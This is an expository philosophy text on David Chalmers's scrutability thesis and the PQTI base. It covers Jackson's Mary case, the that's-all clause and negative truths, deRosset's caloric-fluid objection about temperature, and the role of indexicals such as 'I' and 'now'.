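The usual reason for thinking that P is not enough is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She seems not to know what it is like to see red until she leaves the room and sees something red. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers uses the case to illustrate an *epistemic gap* between P and the truths about experience. If what it is like to see red followed a priori from P, an ideal reasoner in Mary's position could work it out without leaving the room. No amount of reasoning seems to be enough, so it seems not to follow.

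Mary may lack only the concept of this experience, though, in which case everything would follow once she had it. A variation on the story makes this less likely. Someone slips a red card and a green card under her door, without labels. Mary now knows both experiences and can think of each as "this one". She still seems unable to work out from wavelengths and neurons which of the two experiences people have when they look at tomatoes. She could measure the light coming off the cards, but then she would be gathering evidence, not just reasoning.

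Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything when she leaves the room. He thinks people who disagree haven't properly imagined having *all* the physical knowledge. The collection *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* includes his defence of this view and another physicalist reply by Jackson, who no longer accepts the conclusion he first drew from the case. Dennett has a point, since nobody has ever known what Mary is supposed to know. But his objection alone doesn't show how she could reason from the physical facts to what seeing colour is like. Chalmers can defend PQTI without winning this dispute, because if Dennett is right, Q is merely unnecessary.

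If P does leave out experience, it also leaves out some truths about things other than minds. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that to know whether an object is red, one arguably has to know whether it is the sort of object that causes a certain colour experience. They think the same of heat. Nobody is looking at a tomato in a closed, dark fridge, so Q includes no actual experience of it. But a reasoner could work out from P what light the tomato would reflect if somebody opened the door, and what this would do to an onlooker's brain. The reasoner could then use the regularities in Q to infer what the onlooker would experience.

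Q has to describe experiences that no human being has had. If bats are conscious, there may be something it is like to find a moth by its echo, and human languages have no word for it. Even existing words may pick out experiences indirectly, as "the experience that tomatoes usually cause" does. Chalmers and Jackson want Q to use *pure phenomenal concepts*, which pick out an experience by what it is like to have it. Chalmers therefore draws his sentences from an idealized language that can express more than any natural language. A reasoner might need to have the bat's experience to understand some of these sentences. The definition of the a priori allows this, since the experience would supply a concept and not evidence. The drawback is that no human being could understand the whole of Q, so nobody could fully grasp the sentence "If PQTI, then the water is boiling."

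### Experience without physics

Phenomenalists hold that all truths follow from truths about experience, including the experiences people would have in other circumstances, so for them Q would be enough. Chalmers and Jackson agree that Q supports some conclusions about the world beyond experience. With Q and I, Ann would know the character of every experience in her life. If she had an experience as of a large object in front of her, she might reasonably infer that there was a large object there.

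But her experiences give her no guidance about a pebble she never perceives. Other people's experiences would help with some such objects, though perhaps not with a pebble nobody perceives. Even when Ann perceives something, she could have the same experiences and be wrong about it, because of an illusion, false testimony or a bad inference. There might even be no physical world. P rules out that last possibility immediately, and it describes the pebble whether or not anyone perceives it.

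Roderick Chisholm's well-known argument against phenomenalism is less useful here than it looks. Let *N* be "There is a doorknob in front of me", and let *R* be a phenomenalist's analysis of it, along the lines of "If I had the experience of trying to grasp, I would have an experience of contact." Now let *H* be the statement that I am paralysed and have delusions of grasping that never come with any feeling of contact. *N* and *H* are consistent, and together they imply that *R* is false:

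$$(N \wedge H) \Rightarrow \neg R, \quad\text{so}\quad N \not\Rightarrow R$$

*R* therefore cannot be a definition of *N*, and Chisholm thinks that some *H* can be found for any *R* a phenomenalist proposes. This is a serious problem for Carnap, who needed definitions. But scrutability requires only that the truths about experience imply the truth about the doorknob, and Chisholm's argument concerns the reverse implication. The case against using Q alone therefore rests on the sceptical possibilities, where the experiences are the same but the doorknob is missing. A committed phenomenalist would reply that no such possibility remains if Q covers everyone's actual and possible experiences. P would then be unnecessary but harmless.

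### What materialists make of Q

Materialism, or physicalism, is the view that everything is physical, including consciousness. Giving experience its own place in the base may look like a rejection of materialism. In fact, it leaves the question open. Write ⇒ for "has as an a priori consequence", and let *M* be an ordinary truth, such as that the tomato is red. If Q follows from PTI, then whatever follows from the two together also follows from PTI alone:

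$$\frac{PTI \Rightarrow Q \qquad PTI \cup Q \Rightarrow M}{PTI \Rightarrow M}$$

Leuenberger calls this feature *quasi-transitivity* and notes that a priori scrutability has it. If Q does not follow from PTI, then PTI may fail to settle *M* too, but PTI and Q together settle it. Chalmers and Jackson can therefore defend the claim about PQTI without deciding whether Q follows from PTI. However, T must concern P and Q together. If T were the claim that there is nothing beyond what P implies, and experience is something beyond it, T would be false.

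Chalmers's *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* divides the main views of consciousness into six types, and the first three are materialist:

- Type-A materialists, such as Dennett, deny that there is a gap between physics and experience. For them, Q is redundant.
- Type-B materialists accept that Mary could not work out what it is like to see red, but hold that the experience is a physical process. When she leaves the room, she gets a new way of thinking about something she already knew under a physical description. They need Q in the base, even though it describes nothing over and above what P describes.
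- Type-C materialists think there is a gap at present that could in principle be closed. For an ideal reasoner, then, Q is redundant.

On the other three types of view, consciousness involves something irreducible, and philosophers have to expand or rethink the physical picture of nature to accommodate it.

In *Review of David J. Chalmers’ Constructing the World (OUP 2012)*, Polger says that for Chalmers, the question of physicalism is whether Q is scrutable from PTI. Type-B materialists would reject this test because they hold that physicalism can be true even if Q is not scrutable from PTI. To refute type-B materialism, Chalmers needs a further premise to infer a gap in nature from a gap in what reasoners can know a priori. The claim that PQTI is an adequate base does not depend on this premise.

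### How the base changed between 2001 and 2012

In the 2001 paper, P was an enormous sentence that conjoined all the microphysical truths and laws. It did not include macrophysical truths, because Chalmers and Jackson argued that these follow from the microphysical ones. A reasoner can, for example, work out the density of matter in any region from the positions and masses of all the particles, and can tell from the dynamics whether that matter moves as one body. They thought this was only a change of scale and needed no translation between vocabularies.

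Chalmers and Jackson considered one doubt, about whether it is a priori that a system's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts. This is not even true, since a helium nucleus has about 0.75 percent less mass than its two protons and two neutrons would have separately. A reasoner therefore needs the right principle for combining masses. Chalmers and Jackson replied that P could include such principles. They added in a note that it could even include the complete macroscopic description in the language of physics, though they thought this unnecessary. In *Constructing the World*, Chalmers does include the macrophysical truths.

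The newer base is also a class of sentences instead of one sentence, so a truth about Ann's kettle can follow from a few of them. This suits the inferential version of scrutability, since perhaps nobody could know the whole base.

Quantum mechanics gives another reason to include macrophysical truths. The standard description of *N* particles is a wave function, which assigns a number at each time to every point in a space of 3*N* dimensions:

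$$\psi(x_1, y_1, z_1, \ldots, x_N, y_N, z_N, t)$$

Chalmers and Jackson assumed that microphysics includes or implies truths about position, velocity and mass, but on many interpretations of quantum mechanics, particles generally have no definite positions. For simplicity, they suggested assuming something like David Bohm's interpretation, on which particles always have definite positions and the wave function guides their motion. They believed they could defend their main claim on other interpretations too, but with more complications. As deRosset notes, the microphysical truths of quantum mechanics would not take the form of a map of mass and energy in spacetime. The reasoner would then need a way to get from the wave function to the location of a kettle. If P includes macrophysical truths, the reasoner can skip this step, because P already gives the location of a kettle-shaped body of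 matter. The many-worlds interpretation would still need special treatment, since on that view matter is arranged differently in different branches of the universe.

### Whether the base is too rich

The thesis is weaker, and so easier to defend, with the larger 2012 base than with the 2001 one, because whatever follows from a set of truths also follows from any larger set that contains it. As Polger remarks, one can always add more truths to a base, so the interesting question is whether a relatively compact base is enough.

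Raatikainen (2014), in *Critical notice of Chalmers, Constructing the World (2012)*, worried that *bridge laws*, which connect the vocabulary of one subject with that of another, could make the thesis trivial. "Any liquid made of H₂O is water" is a rough example. If the base included a law like this for every everyday word, the everyday truths would follow easily. Q also already contains bridge laws that connect brains with experiences. Chalmers (2014), in *More Thoughts on Constructing the World*, replied that he allows bridge laws in general and excludes them only from the special thesis that microphysics alone is enough. Separate laws for water, kangaroos and everything else would make the base non-compact. Raatikainen answered that the reply was too brief to convince him.

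Chalmers's reply meets the charge of triviality. The laws in Q connect two vocabularies that the base already uses, and the word "water" appears in neither those laws nor the macrophysical truths. Given the composition, consistency and appearance of a patch of wet earth, a reasoner still has to work out that it is mud, and the philosophical dispute is mostly about steps of this kind. Chalmers and Jackson likewise say that they would disagree with their opponents just as much if P included macrophysics from the start. But with the larger base, someone who wants to show that everything follows from microphysics and experience must still argue separately that the macrophysical truths do.

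Compactness limits only the vocabulary, so a compact base can still be enormous. P covers every particle at every time, and Q might need an endless list of regularities if no simple law connects brains with experiences.

Chalmers treats PQTI as a starting point and later tries to make it smaller. He suggests that P might follow from truths about experience, laws and causes, perhaps with the addition of space and time. His method uses what philosophers call a *Ramsey sentence*, after Frank Ramsey. Suppose a physical theory *A* uses the words "charge" and "mass". Its Ramsey sentence replaces them with variables:

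$$A(\text{charge}, \text{mass}) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \exists X\,\exists Y\,A(X, Y)$$

The new sentence states that some pair of properties behaves as the theory describes. A reasoner can then identify charge as whichever property plays the first role. *A* still contains words such as "law" and "cause", which restrict which properties can play the roles. If any properties at all could play them, this approach would be no better than Carnap's attempt to describe the world in purely logical terms.

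Chalmers derives truths about laws from microphysics and microphysics from truths about laws, which may seem circular. He answers that the derivation starts from the microphysical truths in their Ramsey form, including the laws. Truths about causes and laws, also in Ramsey form, follow from these. The original microphysical truths, with words like "charge" restored, then follow from the truths about causes and laws. If this works, the base does not need special words for charge or mass, though it still needs words for experience.

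## The that's-all clause and negative truths

Suppose that there are no ghosts, and that a ghost would be neither a physical thing nor an experience. PQI would then mention no ghosts, but everything in it could still be true if there were one. The laws in P might exclude a ghost that violated them by throwing plates around a kitchen, but not a ghost that did nothing. As deRosset explains, PQI gives no information about whether there are ghosts, so "There are no ghosts" does not follow from it.

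Ordinary counting has the same problem. In the excursus *Scrutability, Supervenience, and Grounding* (2012), Chalmers points out that the truths about seven apples are consistent with there being eight. We can fix this by adding negative truths to the base, such as that there is no apple in this place or in that one, or by adding a single clause stating that these are the only apples. For ghosts, adding negative truths would require a word for every kind of thing that might have existed but does not, and the base would soon stop being compact. PQTI instead uses a single clause, T.

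### Totality before Chalmers

Bertrand Russell (1918) met the problem in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* when he asked how anyone could prove a general claim by checking its instances. His example is "All men are mortal." Suppose we establish that A is a man and mortal, that B is a man and mortal, and so on to the end of the list. To conclude that all men are mortal, we also need the premise that every man is on the list, which is itself a claim about all men. People routinely rely on such premises, as when someone counting the people in a room assumes that nobody is hiding under the tables.

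Russell thought that a list of every particular fact leaves out a further fact, which is that there are no other particular facts. This fact is part of the world, and not just something the proof needs. He called facts of this sort *general facts* and admitted that he did not know how to analyse them.

David Armstrong later tried to account for negative truths with a single *totality fact*. He wanted truthmakers, the things in the world that make truths true, without a separate negative fact for each thing that does not exist. On his view, a property can stand in a relation of "totalling" to a collection of things, as the property of being an electron does to the collection of all electrons. One such fact about everything there is would then account for the absence of ghosts, angels and anything else that does not exist. This fact is still negative in a way because, as Raimondi observes in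 *Something negative about totality facts*, for these to be all the facts just is for there to be no more. A review of Chalmers's book in *Philosophy* (2013) compares T with Armstrong's totality fact, but the two have different purposes. Armstrong wanted to explain what makes negative truths true, whereas Chalmers needs something from which a reasoner can work them out.

Frank Jackson introduced a similar clause to state physicalism. A physicalist thinks that there are no ghosts but may well accept that there could have been. In that case, there is a possible world physically just like ours that also contains a ghost, so not every physical duplicate of our world is like it in all respects. Jackson therefore formulated physicalism as the claim that every *minimal* physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in every respect. A minimal physical duplicate contains nothing beyond what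 it must contain to match our world physically. The world with the added ghost is not minimal, so it is not a counterexample to this claim.

Some philosophers think physicalists concede too much here. Francescotti argues in *The problem of extras and the contingency of physicalism* that physicalism about the mind rules out a world that matches ours physically but differs mentally. Even if Francescotti is right about what is possible, Chalmers still needs T, because the reasoner must exclude ghosts a priori without assuming that physicalism is true.

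### Positive, negative and anti-positive sentences

Russell thought it a matter of taste whether to call general propositions affirmative or negative. "I met no one" sounds negative but can be rephrased as "Everyone is among the people I did not meet." Chalmers's glossary defines the distinction between positive and negative sentences in terms of *outstripping*, which does not depend on phrasing. One scenario outstrips another if it contains an intrinsic duplicate of the other as a proper part. An intrinsic duplicate is exactly alike in itself, whatever surrounds it. So a scenario that contains only a teapot and a ghost outstrips one that contains only an exactly similar teapot.

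A sentence *S* is positive if, whenever it holds in a scenario, it also holds in every scenario that outstrips that one:

$$\mathrm{Pos}(S) \;\leftrightarrow\; \forall w\,\forall w'\,\big[(S \text{ holds in } w \,\wedge\, w' \text{ outstrips } w) \rightarrow S \text{ holds in } w'\big]$$

A sentence is negative if it is not positive, and *anti-positive* if its negation is positive. The last row of the table is an example from deRosset.

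| Sentence | Can an addition make it false? | Can an addition make its negation false? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are ghosts | No | Yes, a ghost | Positive |
| There are no ghosts | Yes, a ghost | No | Negative and anti-positive |
| There are at least seven apples | No | Yes, enough apples to make seven | Positive |
| There are exactly seven apples | Yes, an eighth apple | Yes, a seventh apple where there were six | Negative but not anti-positive |
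| The tallest person is male | Yes, a very tall woman | Yes, a very tall man | Negative but not anti-positive |

Chalmers assumes that every truth follows a priori from some combination of positive and anti-positive truths, so sentences like the last two are not a problem in themselves. "There are exactly seven apples" follows from "There are at least seven apples", which is positive, and "There are not eight or more", which is anti-positive. Similarly, the tallest person is male if some man is 2.5 metres tall and nobody else is that tall or taller. If the reasoner can get the positive truths from PQI and the anti-positive ones with the help of T, the rest should follow.

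### What the clause can assert

T cannot say that PQI is complete in any of the most familiar senses, because that would be false and a base of truths cannot contain a false sentence. PQI is not syntactically complete, because many sentences about kettles are not in PQI and neither are their negations. It is not logically complete, because it does not logically entail every truth. It entails neither that there are ghosts nor that there are none, and definitions of its physical and phenomenal words do not help, since none of them mentions ghosts. Nor is PQI modally complete, which would mean that PQI could not hold without every other truth holding too. If a physical and phenomenal copy of our world could have contained an idle ghost, PQI does not make the absence of ghosts necessary.

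Chalmers's solution is to claim completeness only for positive truths. After considering several proposals in *Constructing the World*, he uses this one:

> T: PQI entails all positive truths a priori.

Write □ for "it is a priori that" and ⊃ for the material conditional. T then has the form

$$\forall S\,\big[(S \text{ is true} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Pos}(S)) \rightarrow \Box(PQI \supset S)\big]$$

"There are no ghosts" is not positive, so it is no counterexample to T, but adding T to PQI lets us derive it. The University of Glasgow's *The Logic of Totality* describes the general pattern. If *p* entails every positive truth, then "*p*, and *p* entails every positive truth" entails every truth, positive or not.

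T concerns a priori entailment rather than necessitation, and the difference matters. If a god existed in every possible world but no reasoning could establish this, PQI would necessitate "There is a god", because anything necessitates a sentence that is true in every possible world. The clause "PQI necessitates every positive truth" could therefore be true whether or not there is such a god, so it would not help a reasoner decide. Chalmers's T would be false if there were such a god, since PQI does not entail a priori that there is one. A reasoner who is given PQTI can therefore conclude that there is no such god.

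T is also a much stronger claim than the phrase "and that's all" suggests. It is true only if every positive truth follows a priori from PQI, which is a large part of what Chalmers wants to show. If some positive moral truth did not follow from PQI, T would be false, and Chalmers would have to add moral truths to the base and revise T to mention them. So T cannot be used to argue that positive truths are scrutable. The arguments for this have to work from PQI alone, and T then extends the result to negative truths.

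Chalmers's glossary also gives a more general definition, on which a that's-all sentence states that the actual scenario is a *minimal* scenario satisfying some description. In other words, the description holds in the actual scenario and the actual scenario does not outstrip any other in which the description holds. Leuenberger (2014), in *Total Logic*, builds on a suggestion by Chalmers and Jackson to add a "that's it" operator to propositional logic. In an abstract for a talk at the University of Glasgow, he analyses "*p*, and that's it" as

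$$p \wedge B\neg p$$

where *B* works like the "necessarily" of modal logic. If *B* is read as "in every scenario that this one outstrips", the formula means that *p* is true here and would be false in any smaller scenario. If *p* is "There are at least seven apples", the formula holds in a scenario that contains seven apples and nothing else. With a chair added, it fails, since the chair could go and *p* would still be true.

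Infinite scenarios cause a technical problem for this definition. An infinite row of identical, evenly spaced particles contains a duplicate of itself, because dropping the first particle leaves a row just like the original. By this definition, the row outstrips itself. The definition needs a further condition, for example that the smaller scenario must not contain a duplicate of the larger one.

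The two versions of T are close but not equivalent. A scenario might contain something beyond PQI without making any additional *positive* sentence true. Such a scenario would not be minimal, but Chalmers's version of T could still hold in it. This difference matters in the case of temperature.

Neither version adds much in subjects such as mathematics, since a priori truths follow from any base, with or without a that's-all clause. Krämer (2023) addresses the corresponding problem for necessary truths. On the usual notion of entailment, every truth entails every necessary truth, so any truth counts as complete with respect to a subject that contains only necessary truths. He therefore develops a stricter notion of entailment for "that's it" clauses about such subjects.

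### Deriving that there are no ghosts

Let *A* be "There are ghosts". With T in the base, the derivation is short:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&1.\quad \Box\,\mathrm{Pos}(A) && \text{adding things to a scenario with a ghost leaves the ghost there}\\
&2.\quad \neg\Box(PQI \supset A) && \text{PQI does not entail a priori that there are ghosts}\\
&3.\quad \Box\neg\Box(PQI \supset A) && \text{from 2, by the S5-like principle}\\
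&4.\quad \Box\big[T \supset \big((A \wedge \mathrm{Pos}(A)) \supset \Box(PQI \supset A)\big)\big] && \text{from the content of T}\\
&5.\quad \Box(T \supset \neg A) && \text{from 1, 3 and 4}\\
&6.\quad \Box(PQTI \supset \neg A) && \text{from 5, since PQTI includes T}
\end{aligned}
$$

If there were ghosts, their existence would be a positive truth. T implies that every positive truth follows a priori from PQI, and the existence of ghosts does not. So if T is true, there are no ghosts.

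Line 3 requires a principle about apriority itself, namely that if something is not a priori, then it is a priori that it is not:

$$\neg\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\neg\Box\varphi$$

The modal logic S5 has a matching principle that whatever is not necessary is necessarily not necessary. Without a principle of this kind, line 2 could be true but impossible to know by reasoning alone, in which case the reasoner could not establish line 6 a priori.

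The principle is easy to accept for ghosts. A reasoner can conceive of a scenario in which PQI holds and there are no ghosts, and so can see that PQI does not entail that there are ghosts. As a general rule, however, the principle demands a lot of ideal reasoning. The corresponding principle fails for proof in a formal system of arithmetic. If such a system could prove even one true claim of the form "This system does not prove φ", it could prove that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem does not refute Chalmers's principle, because his reasoner is not limited to any one formal system. But the reasoner must be able to recognise when no proof exists, which takes more than the ability to find every proof there is.

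### Additions that take something away

Hawthorne's *Blocking Definitions of Materialism* describes a *blocker*, an immaterial extra that, unlike an idle ghost, affects other things. Suppose an angel could cast a spell that changed nothing physical but stopped anyone from feeling pain. "Somebody is in pain" is still a positive sentence, because a world under the spell lacks our world's pain and so does not contain a duplicate of our world. But P alone would not guarantee that the sentence is true, since P also holds in the world under the spell. Philosophers disagree about whether blockers are possible. Blockers of this kind do not threaten PQTI, because Q specifies who is in pain, and no scenario in which Q holds can lack that pain.

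deRosset finds a more serious difficulty with the word "temperature", which PQI does not contain. Scientists identify the temperature of a fluid with its mean molecular kinetic energy (MMKE). deRosset assumes for the sake of argument that it is a priori that temperature is whatever *best plays the temperature role*, which includes making thermometers rise and causing sensations of heat.

In one scenario, there is a substance that P does not describe, which deRosset calls caloric fluid after an abandoned theory of heat. Usually, fast-moving molecules affect the fluid, which then makes the thermometer rise. Unlike MMKE, the fluid also explains why hot sauce and muscle balm feel hot even when their molecules are moving no faster than usual. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, attracts extra caloric fluid. The fluid therefore plays the temperature role better than MMKE does, so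 temperature in this scenario is not MMKE, even though everything in PQI is true.

"Temperature is not MMKE" is not a positive sentence, because adding to a scenario can make it false. A reasoner therefore cannot use T as in the ghost derivation, which would require showing that the sentence is positive and that PQI does not entail it. In a scenario where caloric fluid is common, and temperature is therefore not MMKE, the sentence is true. If a vast region is added where molecules act on thermometers directly, the fluid becomes a local anomaly and MMKE plays the temperature role best over the scenario as a whole, so the sentence becomes false.

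"Temperature is MMKE" is not positive either, since adding enough caloric fluid would make it false. Even "There is caloric fluid" is not positive, because deRosset defines the fluid as something that *typically* comes between molecular motion and its effects, and the added region can change what is typical. Each of these sentences is therefore neither positive nor anti-positive.

"The tallest person is male" is also neither positive nor anti-positive. A man's height stays the same when more people are added, though, so a positive truth about him and an anti-positive truth about everyone else settle it. But how well something plays the temperature role can depend on what happens elsewhere. "Nothing plays the role better than MMKE" would settle the matter, but it is no more anti-positive than the sentence it is supposed to support. deRosset concludes that there is no clear way to derive truths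 about temperature from truths outside this family.

The objection applies to more than the identity of temperature. According to deRosset, any claim that uses "temperature" in this way is neither positive nor anti-positive. If so, even "Water boils at 100 degrees" is not positive, although Chalmers counts it among the ordinary truths, which are all supposed to be positive. The objection depends on the assumption that temperature is by definition the *best* player of its role. Chalmers could reject that assumption, but he would then need another account of how a reasoner tells what temperature is.

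### Whether a better clause would help

Scientists identified temperature with MMKE without first searching the universe for caloric fluid. deRosset, developing an idea of Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, suggests that they relied on simplicity. They were entitled to assume that the causal links between temperature and its effects have a simple structure, with no undetected intermediate cause. The question is then whether this assumption follows a priori from PQTI.

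The claim that the structure is simple does not follow in the way the absence of ghosts does, because it is another claim that additions can make true or false. Caloric fluid would make the structure complex, but a large enough region of simple causation would make the complex part an unimportant exception. deRosset also considers Chalmers's principle that people can know every knowable truth about the macroscopic natural world from introspection and from perception of qualities in the environment such as shape, mass and colour. If caloric fluid existed, it would typically cause our sensations of heat, so its presence would be one of the qualities people perceive. Its total absence would then be part of the evidence that temperature is MMKE, but the reasoner still cannot infer that absence from PQTI.

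Chalmers answers that PQTI very plausibly describes a simple world, and therefore implies that the world is simple. deRosset replies that PQI together with caloric fluid and a suitably revised that's-all clause would also describe a fairly simple world. The reasoner needs to know that the world is simple in one particular respect, which doesn't follow from its being simple overall.

Another reply is to find a positive sentence that follows from "There is caloric fluid", which is not itself positive. Let *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on be all the conceivable substances that could turn out to be caloric fluid. The sentence "*C*₁ exists or *C*₂ exists or ..." is plausibly positive, since adding to a scenario never removes a substance from it. As with ghosts, a reasoner could use T to show that none of these substances exists, and then infer that there is no caloric fluid.

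deRosset doubts the first step, from caloric fluid to the disjunction. Let *C*(*s*) mean that *s* is a conceivable candidate for being caloric fluid. Since the list includes every candidate, he grants that, for each substance, it is a priori that if it is a candidate, it is on the list:

$$\forall s\,\Box\big(C(s) \supset (s = C_1 \vee s = C_2 \vee \ldots)\big)$$

But the reply requires it to be a priori that *every* candidate is on the list:

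$$\Box\,\forall s\,\big(C(s) \supset (s = C_1 \vee s = C_2 \vee \ldots)\big)$$

The step from the first formula to the second moves "it is a priori that" from inside "for every *s*" to outside it. This inference corresponds to the *Barcan formula* in modal logic and is not valid in general. For example, suppose a list names every concrete object. For each object, it may be a priori that this object is on the list, because it is a priori that *C*₁ is *C*₁, that *C*₂ is *C*₂, and so on. But it is not a priori that there are no other concrete objects. This is very close to Russell's point about the list of men. deRosset allows that the inference might be valid in the special case of caloric fluid, but he thinks Chalmers would need to argue for this.

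A reasoner may be able to rule out caloric fluid without listing the forms it might take. If the fluid were made entirely of physical things, as mud is, then P would describe those things and how they move, and an ideal reasoner could find out from P whether they come between fast-moving molecules and thermometers. If the fluid were not made of physical things, then the sentence "Some substance in space is neither an experience nor made of physical things" would be true. This sentence seems to be positive, and PQI does not entail it, so T excludes it.

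This argument works only if additions cannot change what counts as physical. Chalmers's proposal for shrinking the base identifies charge and mass as whichever properties play certain roles. If they too must play those roles *best*, adding something to the world could change which properties they are. The problem about temperature would then also arise for the vocabulary of physics.

deRosset also leaves room for a different version of T, and the definition in terms of minimal scenarios is a promising candidate. His objection treats caloric fluid as an *addition* to a scenario in which temperature is MMKE. If so, the scenario with the fluid outstrips the one without it, and PQI holds in both. The scenario with the fluid is therefore not minimal, and a clause requiring a minimal scenario excludes it whether or not "There is caloric fluid" is a positive sentence.

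A minimality clause might not meet the objection. Molecules act on thermometers directly in the scenario without the fluid, but through the fluid in the scenario with it. If direct action is part of a scenario's intrinsic character, the scenario with the fluid does not contain a duplicate of the one without it. The fluid would then resemble the angel's spell more than the idle ghost, and both scenarios could be minimal. So whether the clause meets the objection depends on whether acting directly is a feature in its own right or merely the absence of anything in between.

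## Indexical truths: who and when one is

Suppose that P, Q and T describe the world completely. Ann could know all of this and still not know which of the people described she is or which moment is the present. The last part of the base, I, gives her this information.

Words such as "I", "now" and "here" are *indexicals*. In *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, the philosopher John Perry explains that what such a word refers to depends on both its meaning and facts about the utterance. For example, "I" refers to whoever says it.

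### Perry's shopper and Lewis's gods

In 1979 Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. After several trips round the same counter, Perry realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he formed a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess." Even the belief "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

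The shopper was ignorant of many ordinary facts, so a fuller description of the supermarket might have helped him. David Lewis, also in 1979, removed this possibility by imagining two gods who know every truth about their world that can be stated without indexicals. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows that there is a god on each mountain and what each god throws, but according to Lewis, he may still not know which god he is.

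The same thing can happen with time. In *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, Ball describes a god who exists for many years and does not know whether it is now a certain moment in January or another in March. Ball suggests that the god may have an equally perfect view of every time and so cannot tell which one she is viewing the world from.

It may seem that one of Lewis's gods could notice that he feels cold and then look up in Q which god feels cold. But "I feel cold" is already a truth about himself, and he knows it by introspection, which counts as experience. He cannot get it from P, Q and T by reasoning alone. Let *M* be "I live on the tallest mountain", and write ◇ for "a priori reasoning cannot rule out that". Then

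$$\Diamond(PQT \wedge M) \quad\text{and}\quad \Diamond(PQT \wedge \neg M)$$

Chalmers calls a possible description *epistemically complete* if it leaves no further sentence open in this way. PQT is therefore not epistemically complete.

Following Lewis, many philosophers represent a possibility as a *centred world*, which is a world together with a marked individual and a marked time:

$$\text{scenario} = (w, x, t)$$

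PQT describes *w*, which is the same for both gods. They are ignorant only of *x*, and Ball's god only of *t*.

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that indexicals are special. They argue that Perry's shopper is like anyone who knows a thing under one name and fails to recognise it under another. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but does not believe that Clark Kent can, and her mistake has nothing to do with the word "I". This is a reasonable account of the shopper, but it does not remove the need for indexicals in a scrutability base. A complete description of Lois's world would show one man putting on and taking off a costume, so she could work out from it that Superman is Clark Kent. The gods could not work out from such a description which god each of them is. A scrutability base therefore has to include some indexicals, even if they play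 no special part in explaining action.

### What I contains

I contains sentences of the form "I am *D*₁" and "Now is *D*₂", where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are descriptions in the vocabulary of P and Q. These sentences identify the speaker and the present time within the world that PQT describes. *D*₁ cannot be "Ann", and *D*₂ cannot be "Tuesday", because the base contains neither word. For Ann, *D*₁ might describe a body with a certain shape and path through space and time, along with the experiences that go with it. She could then work out from P and Q that the people around this body call her "Ann" and call the present day "Tuesday".

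"Here" does not need a sentence of its own, since it refers to the place where I am now. Ball suggests that "left" and "right" may also raise cases like those of the gods. If so, a full list of indexicals might need to be a little longer.

"I am *D*₁" is true when Ann says it and false when Ben does, so there is no single set of base truths for everyone. PQT is the same for all subjects, but each subject at each moment needs a different set of indexical truths, I. The base remains compact because everyone's I uses the same few indexicals.

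The word "I" also complicates the picture of a demon outside the world who reasons in conditionals. To work out what follows from Ann's base, the demon has to suppose that it *is* Ann. It can suppose this without believing it, just as it can suppose that the lakes contain XYZ. But if Ann is bad at arithmetic, the demon is also supposing that it is bad at arithmetic, so it needs Chalmers's insulated idealization to remain confident in its own sums.

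### Symmetrical worlds and the two tubes

*D*₁ is supposed to single out one subject, but this may not always be possible. Suppose a distant planet has matched Earth molecule for molecule until now, and a twin of Ann there has had the same experiences as her. Tomorrow Ann's kettle will break and her twin's will not. Ann cannot infer this about her own kettle from PQT and her memories, because her memories fit both women. PQT does distinguish the two women, because P covers the future. If *D*₁ describes the woman whose kettle breaks tomorrow, Ann can infer from PQT and "I am *D*₁" that her kettle will break.

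Now suppose that the universe is perfectly symmetrical. The two planets match for all time, and each is related to everything else in the same way. Every description in the vocabulary of P and Q that fits Ann also fits her twin, so even the most specific *D*₁ fails to single her out. Ann can still work out the other truths about herself. If her kettle breaks tomorrow, so does her twin's, so she can work out that hers will break without knowing which woman she is. The only question left open is which of the two she is, and she can express an answer only by saying "I am this one."

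Symmetry within a single subject is harder to deal with. The philosopher David Austin imagined a man who looks through two tubes, one with each eye, and sees a red spot through each. He cannot tell whether there are two spots or one. He can think of "this spot" and "that spot", but he has no description that fits one and not the other.

A variation shows what is missing from the base. Suppose there are two spots, one made by paint and the other by a lamp. The man's two experiences of red are exactly alike, and he has no sense of which eye each comes from. PQT includes the fact that one comes from the paint and the other from the lamp. From "I am *D*₁" he learns that he is the man having both. He still cannot work out whether *this* experience comes from the paint, because "I" refers to him as a whole, and he has both experiences.

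Cases like this lead Chalmers to allow a *phenomenal demonstrative*, which is a "this" that refers to a present experience. His glossary lists it with "I" and "now" as one of the *primitive indexicals*. The man's I can then be

$$I = \{\text{I am } D_1,\ \text{now is } D_2,\ \text{this is } D_3\}$$

where *D*₃ describes an experience caused by paint.

One might doubt whether anyone could attend separately to two experiences with exactly the same character. If one seemed further to the left, for instance, Q would include that difference, and the man could use it to tell them apart. But allowing "this" adds only one word, and it might make "I" and "now" unnecessary. "I" could perhaps mean "the subject of this experience", and "now" "the time of this experience".

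### Why "water" needs I

Indexical truths affect many sentences that contain no obvious indexical. Suppose that the lakes of Earth contain H₂O and the lakes of a distant planet in the same universe contain XYZ. A woman on that planet uses "water" much as Ann does, but for XYZ.

PQT describes the lakes of both planets but does not specify which are near *me*, so neither woman can work out from PQT alone what her word "water" refers to. With I added, Ann can work out that the lakes around her contain H₂O, and therefore that water is H₂O. Even "Water boils at 100 degrees" depends on I, since the other liquid might boil at a different temperature.

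Chalmers's glossary calls words like "water" *Twin-Earthable*, after the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of a planet with XYZ in its lakes. Roughly, a word is Twin-Earthable if someone whose mind works exactly as the speaker's does, and who has the same experiences, could use it to refer to something else. "Water" is Twin-Earthable and "two" presumably is not. (Ann's body contains H₂O and an XYZ-drinker's does not, so the two women cannot match in their chemistry. They need only match in how their minds work and in what they experience.)

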